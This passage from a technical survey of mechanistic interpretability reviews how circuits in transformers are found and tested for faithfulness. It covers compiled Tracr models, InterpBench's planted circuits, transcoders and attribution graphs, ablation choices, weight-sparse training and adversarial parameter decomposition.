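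One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. On the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile the program, Tracr converts it to a graph, lists the values each variable can take, translates each instruction into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and writes out the weights. Twelve of the resulting model's 14 residual stream dimensions encode the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation, so a search for the circuit should return exactly those two components.

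Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier to interpret. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no two variables share dimensions. They also often have more layers than they need and much larger embeddings than ordinary transformers, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Tracr leaves out normalisation, so one head cannot change another's effect by changing the length of the residual stream vector.

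### Six circuits and three strict tests

Shi and colleagues applied their three tests to two Tracr models and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. To test preservation, they checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to score better on a random input. To test localisation, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's scores were statistically independent of the full model's. If the scores are dependent, the remaining network still has information relevant to the task.

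Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than a useless edge. Shi and colleagues measured how much a useless edge matters by adding random paths to the circuit and deleting one of the added edges.

| Circuit | Network | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Fraction of "x" tokens | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
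| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | small trained transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (name the next variable in Python documentation) | small trained transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect-object identification | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (give an end year later than the start year) | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests, so the failures are not simply due to tests that are impossible to pass. Researchers may have found the wrong circuits, or trained networks may not confine a task to a small set of edges. The compiled models cannot show which explanation is right, because they have no backup components like those in GPT-2 small. The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the preservation and localisation tests when they detect no problem, and Shi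 and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed, but they still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But many of their edges were unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

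### Planting a circuit by training

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known algorithms while keeping weights similar to those of ordinary networks. The algorithms for 85 of them come from Tracr models, and the last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to particular components of the new transformer. Training then penalises wrong answers and any interchange intervention whose result differs from that of the same swap in the algorithm.

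These penalties alone allow components outside the planned circuit to influence the answer, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained networks this way. They therefore added a strictness penalty,

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\left(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\right)$$

where $V$ is a component outside the circuit, $y_b$ is the correct answer for input $b$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V$ takes its value from input $s$. The penalty is zero if swapping $V$ never changes the answer. Training continued until the networks passed every swap of both sorts on a validation set.

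This gives a known circuit only in a limited sense. The four-unit network from earlier would satisfy both penalties with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ as the planned circuit, although $h_3$ is idle in every intact run. The benchmark's indirect-object model is similarly ambiguous because it assigns each step to a whole layer of four heads without specifying which of them perform it.

Planting also fails often. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the benchmark by the same method. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and another took too long to compile, which left eight. The benchmark therefore includes only algorithms that this training procedure can plant, which may be easier to recover than others.

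Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) used ten InterpBench models and four published circuits to test whether behavioural faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They made rivals to each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others without changing its size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's under a given ablation. Separately, they counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, always resampling everything outside the circuit. For the greater-than task only, they counted valid completions instead.

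The two measures often disagreed. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and a rival. In those cases, the favoured circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average. Resampling favoured the worse circuit in only 1% of comparisons on the same model.

A high behavioural score did not identify the planted circuit either. Geng and colleagues ran an automatic search method on the same models and kept circuits the same size as the planted one. In several models, these circuits gave the full model's answer on 100% of new prompts, while the planted circuit did so on about 98% or 99%. Because their scores differ, these circuits cannot be identical to the planted one, though they may share most of their edges with it.

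Geng and colleagues suspected that the ablated surroundings caused the wrong rankings. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that a score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the outside signals to their values from the intact run, leaving the circuits unchanged. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that originally used resampling ablation. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and counted a success if any one worked, so the result shows that the surroundings can determine which circuit looks better, but not how often restoring them at random would help. In this experiment, "better" refers only to performance in isolated runs.

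### Substitutes for a network's own parts

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train substitutes whose parts are easier to interpret. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the same activations it receives, and parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights.

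A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output with few active features, which doesn't require computing that output the way the MLP does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested how well the parts a transcoder learns match the MLP's real parts. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, and a perfect transcoder would recover those vectors.

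The transcoder's output error was only 1% on a normalised scale, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly even when its parts differ considerably from the layer's own.

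### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the most influential method of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^k$ is the stream at layer $k$, the features there have activations

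$$a^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^k x^k)$$

where JumpReLU keeps a value above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell} a^k$$

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a sparsity penalty,

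$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\rVert$ is the length of a single long vector made by joining everything that feature $i$ writes to all layers, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants.

Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models by replacing every MLP in a network with the transcoder's predictions. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

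To explain a particular prompt, they make a local replacement model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the intact run, and they add an error term to each layer equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. If an MLP writes 5 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2. The error term stays at 2 when the input changes, so if the real MLP would then write 1 and the transcoder would predict 2.5, the local model gives 4.5 instead of 1.

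The exact match is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match exactly, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature affects the input of another linearly, so each edge has a definite weight

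$$A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input. The edges into a feature sum to its total input. Since a full graph can have millions of edges, Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They note that the same steps also work with a model's own neurons as nodes.

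### Checking the graphs against the model

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, shows some features computing the sum's last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

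In a broader check over 20 prompts, they ablated features one by one and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another, they disturbed the local replacement model and the real model in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This result supports short stretches of a graph much better than a path from the input to the answer.

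Some of the confirmations are also easier to obtain than they seem. Both the graph and the experiments hold attention fixed, so one feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to appear, and only the indirect effects are a real test. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried a range of layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect. They also often set features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed too little. These features are never negative in an intact run, so experiments that make them negative fail Craver and colleagues' condition that forced activity should match natural activity.

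Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts on which the method explains very little. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows the model copying the letter but not how it picked the right option, because that choice happens in the attention patterns, which the method fixes in advance. On a deliberately misspelled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the misspelled tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

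### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original network lacks. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on varied random inputs recovers almost exactly these units.

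Olah then made one input appear again and again in the training data. This point, $p$, has a 1 in each of its first three positions and zeros elsewhere. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Olah calls it a datapoint feature, because it responds specifically to $p$ and then produces $p$. The original network treats each position separately and has no unit for this combination.

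Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the input $p$, the dot product $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the ReLU returns $3 - 2 = 1$ and the feature writes $p$, the correct answer. If only two of the first three entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the ReLU returns 0. The genuine solution uses three active features on $p$ and the false one uses only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising whenever $p$ is common enough. Olah found that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether datapoint features form.

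The mechanisms give different outputs as soon as the input moves away from $p$. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.7, the network's first three outputs are 0.7, 1 and 1. With the ordinary features off, as they are on $p$, the datapoint feature makes all three outputs 0.7, because it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes, makes this dependence visible. For the first three positions at $p$, the network and the datapoint feature have the Jacobians

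$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, penalises the sum of the squared differences between the entries,

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2,$$

which is 6 here. Computing the full tables for a large layer would be very expensive, so Olah uses an average that is equivalent,

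$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}}v\rVert_2^2,$$

over random vectors $v$, with a constant $K$. Each $v$ is a small push to the input, and the penalty compares the two responses. For $v = (1, -1, 0)$ the network's output changes by $(1, -1, 0)$, while the datapoint feature's output does not change at all.

With this penalty the datapoint feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the work preliminary and notes two weaknesses in the method. First, a transcoder can lower the penalty artificially by learning barely active features with large weights, which produce the right derivatives with little loss of sparsity. Second, matching the Jacobian exactly may be undesirable in a real model, where one neuron often serves several features. The Jacobian then includes small side effects of this sharing,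 which a readable explanation should leave out.

Transcoders for large models differ from the original layers by this measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the Jacobians of six published transcoders agree with those of the original layers in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the models' own neurons. Almost all of the remaining agreement came from transcoder features that correspond to single neurons, and the other features added little except in the last few layers.

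### A multi-step circuit turned into single steps

A transcoder for a single layer has to predict that layer's output from its input, which limits how far the transcoder's computation can differ from the network's. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because an early feature can write directly to a late layer. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the effects of this difference on a small network with known weights.

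The network computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or $-1$. Its first layer has four neurons:

- $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$
- $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$
- $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1)$
- $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

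The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. In the network, the second layer computes the answer from the first layer's results, and the answer is lost if that layer's one neuron is removed. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

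It is easy to write a one-step version by hand:

$$\hat{i} = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\right)$$

The sum runs over the four choices of signs, one for each input combination on which the answer is 1. This formula agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. It also agrees on fractional inputs between $-1$ and 1, because two differences of at most 2 can add up to more than 3 only if both exceed 1. Comparing outputs in that range therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but intervening on the first layer can. If an experimenter sets that layer's results to zero before they reach the second layer, the network's answer becomes 0, while the one-step formula still gives 1.

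The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because writing to additional layers adds little to it once a feature is active. When both pairs differ, a faithful account has three active features, two in the first layer and one in the second, each writing a value of 1. With $c = 1$, their total penalty is $3\tanh(1) \approx 2.28$ times $\lambda$. A single feature that writes all three values has a combined output vector of length $\sqrt{3}$, so its penalty is only $\tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94$ times $\lambda$.

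Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in their own graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues consider shorter paths an advantage when successive layers only amplify one signal, but acknowledge that the cross-layer version is unfaithful if the mutual reinforcement really happens in the model.

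*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also reports preliminary comparisons in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, the two methods gave different explanations of how the model predicts "sell" as the next verb in a list from a common software licence. The single-layer graph combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling, while the cross-layer graph looked like simple memorisation of the licence.

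Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. This makes it less likely that the features are artefacts of the single-layer transcoders. But nobody knows the model's true circuit for this sentence, so the cross-layer graph could still be more accurate than the single-layer one.

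### How far results on toy networks carry over

A method that recovers the circuit of a compiled or planted network may still fail on a language model, which uses the same components for many tasks and has backups for some of them. Geng and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they used resampling to compare circuits produced by automatic search, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs from planted networks and 18.0% of pairs from pretrained language models. The tasks and the circuits compared also differed between the two groups, so the gap may have other causes.

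A failure on a toy network may not recur in a large one either. The Boolean network has only four input combinations on which the answer is 1, so a one-step lookup table needs only four features. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 21 neurons, while the lookup table would need a separate feature for each of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A cross-layer transcoder with fewer features than that might have to represent the intermediate step.

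## Circuits cut out of trained models and run alone

Researchers usually test a circuit proposed for an ordinary trained model by running it alone. This test can mislead because removing the rest of the model can create the mechanism that the researchers then find. This happens with the backup unit in the four-unit network, but it can also happen without a backup, when active components cancel each other out.

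Suppose one component of a model adds 2 to the logit of the word "when" after a female name and subtracts 2 after a male name, while a second component does the opposite. In the intact model the two cancel, so the name's gender has no effect on that word. If a researcher deletes the second component, the deletion creates a rule that favours "when" after female names, even though the first component's weights are unchanged.

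The risk grows when a computer chooses which components to delete by how the deletions affect performance on the task. A network with 1,000 components has more than $10^{57}$ subsets of 30, and each subset is in effect a different network. Searching through them resembles training, except that the search deletes components instead of adjusting weights.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Even for a fixed circuit, the score depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they replaced a component's whole output or only its input to one later component, what value they replaced it with, and whether they treated each token position separately.

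Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit gap between the right and wrong names when they replaced whole components outside it with average activations at specific token positions. Replacing single connections instead gave much higher scores. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ignoring token positions. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, so by that measure the gap is larger in the circuit alone than in the whole model.

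The circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts varied widely under either method, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still match it poorly on many of the sentences it is meant to explain.

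The type of ablation can even change which circuit counts as correct, as it does in a compiled Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. One connection in this model carries only token positions to the attention head. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing this signal with its value from another text (resampling) changes nothing, while replacing it with zero (zero ablation) destroys information the head needs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods that used resampling but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues found that versions adapted to work on connections recovered the resampling circuit perfectly.

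They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. In the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. When average values are used instead, the tendency to produce a name is already supplied, so the circuit only needs the parts that pick the right one. Specifying the ablation removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't establish that the circuit works the same way inside the intact model.

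### Training models to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits simpler by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept shrank during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

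They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise a combination of task error and the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful slope for the optimiser to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

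At the same error, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value then selects the matching closing mark.

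Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as both sufficient and necessary. The error on the task stayed low when they set everything outside the circuit to its average, and performance fell severely when they removed only the circuit from the full model. But the two experiments could succeed for different reasons, because a node might perform one function that the full model needs and a different function that makes the isolated circuit work.

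Their work on nested lists provides better evidence because it includes a prediction about the unpruned model. The circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. If the unpruned model uses this circuit, it should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly. It did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

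Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability.

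### The same pruning on a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the procedure on two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing pronouns and for a simplified indirect-object task, though the advantage was weaker for predicting question marks. The circuits also looked interpretable. In an important change to the procedure, Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits.

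The ordinary pronoun task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori replaced these answers with arbitrary words, so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the required word. Reaching a similar loss on the ordinary task required about 10 nodes.

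The real task took 10 nodes and the nonsense task took 30, which suggests that training had built something useful for the real task. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring but considers 30 nodes very few for a nonsense task. The nonsense task is a useful control because it shows how much of a circuit's success the search could have produced by itself.

As a precedent for the problem, Drori cites earlier work that got good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights, just by choosing which parts to mask out. The weights stayed unchanged, so all the fit to the task came from the choice of mask. The better-known lottery ticket hypothesis is different because it concerns small subnetworks that perform well after further training.

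One reader of Drori's post objected that searching enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, yet we can still learn a screw's purpose by looking at it. The objection is fair if we already know that somebody made the screw. In a pruned network, however, it is disputed whether the circuit existed before pruning, since the search may have assembled it.

### Parts that change their work

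Drori also compared nodes in the pruned and original models. In the original, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as one would expect in a model choosing a pronoun. The pruned circuit uses the same head but contains none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every token instead of picking out the name. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the head's average over all the tokens mostly carries information about the name.

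Other nodes changed what they respond to:

| Task | Activity in the pruned model | Activity in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Indirect object | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not separate questions from statements |

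In the first row, the node distinguishes male from female names in both models, though in different ways. The last two rows are more damaging to the circuit explanation because, in the original model, each node lacks the information that its role in the circuit requires. A reader of the circuit diagram would be misled about what these nodes normally do, even though each node exists and is active when the intact model runs.

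### A rule that the model does not use

The simplified indirect-object task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and two rules give the right answer on all of these. One picks the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, and the other picks the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's.

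The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The original model did the task correctly on 81% of same-gender sentences and 89% of the others, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying the initial settings of the masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits followed the second rule, which the model does not use, and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. Each of these circuits performed well on the sentences used to select it, so the mistake appeared only when it was tested on a new kind of sentence.

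### The effect of normalisation

Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Pruning removes most of the layers' output, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. A few nodes that have little influence in the full model may then be enough to determine the circuit's answer.

To test this, Drori ran the original model first, saved the numbers it divides its activations by, and reused them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The change also made the circuits better at same-gender sentences in the larger of the two models compared, but worse in the smaller one. Fixing the divisors removes one artificial advantage but doesn't make the circuits reliably faithful. The difference between the two models may also be due to luck in the pruning settings, which Drori chose once for each model and task and then used in all 100 runs.

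### What the criticism covers

Drori notes that these results are evidence against the pruning method and don't show much about whether sparse training is worthwhile. A sparse model could have simple mechanisms that a poor search fails to find. Gao and colleagues, unlike Drori, replaced removed nodes with their averages. Drori acknowledges that doing the same might have made the circuits more faithful. But the circuits would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

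A commenter under the post, apparently from Gao's team, praised the comparison of nodes before and after pruning as especially clear. The commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because the team had generally found the opposite, and wondered what would happen in models trained without normalisation. The commenter did not dispute the main finding or say how often the same failures occur in the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

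Drori tried to find a better measure by listing the 20 nodes whose removal most damaged the original model and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, in no recognisable pattern, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations within their normal range. A circuit could reasonably leave such nodes out, so a low score does not prove that it misdescribes the computation.

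### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Another reply to Drori, from a researcher working on parameter decomposition, attributes the problem to cancellation. A search that is free to delete any nodes can delete ones that matter but whose effects offset one another, or keep some nodes while deleting those that offset them. In the proposed remedy, the researcher chooses the nodes to keep, and a second optimiser, called the adversary, searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal makes the result as bad as possible, instead of deleting them all at once.

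In the example with $2g$ and $-2g$, the circuit that keeps only the first component passes the ordinary test. The adversary can restore the second component, which brings the total back to zero and shows that the circuit is flawed.

The new test also changes which components count as important. Suppose a third component contributes $3g$, so the full total is $3g + 2g - 2g = 3g$. Keeping only the third component gives the right total when the other two are both absent or both present. But the adversary can restore just the one that writes $-2g$, which reduces the total to $g$. The circuit must include all three components to keep the total at $3g$ whatever the adversary does. Including them all makes sense if the aim is to describe which components act in the intact run, since all three do.

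However, an adversary with complete freedom would be too strict. Suppose that 100 unused parts of a network each add 0.1 or $-0.1$ of noise to a logit. With random signs, their total is typically around 1 in size. An adversary that keeps only the positive half can raise it to about 5 and change the output, even though the parts are unused. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore make the adversary use one setting for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate their method. It can then exploit a flaw that affects many texts but cannot easily fit the noise in a single text. They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust an explanation should be.

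### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team is at the interpretability company Goodfire, use this test to divide up a model's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It measures how far its input points in the direction $V_c$ and multiplies $U_c$ by that amount to give its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training pushes it towards zero.

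A separate network looks at the model's activations on a text and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. (This $g$ has nothing to do with gender.) An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay on, and 0 means that anyone should be able to remove it, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. To test these claims, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

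$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c = 1$, the multiplier is always 1. If $g_c = 0$, the multiplier equals $r_c$, so the subcomponent can run at any strength up to its full one.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an adversary picks the values $r_c$ |
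| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values $r_c$ are random |
| Importance minimality | Giving many subcomponents high importance at the same token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | A large $\Delta$ |

Both reconstruction losses measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The adversary adjusts its values step by step in the direction that increases the loss. Frequency minimality discourages the method from combining two unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent. The penalty for one subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens is slightly larger than the total penalty for two that are each important on a quarter.

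Bushnaq and colleagues trained the test model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever meaningfully important. On average, 205 had non-zero importance at any one token.

Removing only the remainder and running all the subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised it to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. So the decomposition captures much of the model's behaviour but misses a good deal of what it learned later.

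It resisted the adversary only to a limited extent. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore nearly destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could resist the adversary much longer.

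### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues tested what the adversary adds by searching for the parts that predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Starting from the same set of subcomponents, they pruned once with an adversary and once without. The table gives the probability of "her" when the subcomponents pruned away are absent, running at random strengths, or set by the adversary. The full model's probability is 0.586.

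| Pruning method | Parts kept | Others absent | Others random | Others adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" as a verb that often has a pronoun after it. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The same two pathways are the most prominent in the larger set, and removing one of the six from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". So the small circuit does identify parts that matter, but it omits many others that suppress rival words or otherwise affect the result.

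When run alone, both circuits also give "her" a higher probability than the full model's 0.586. This is partly because the search rewards a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the full model. An adversary cannot correct for that, because its only objective is to make the prediction worse.

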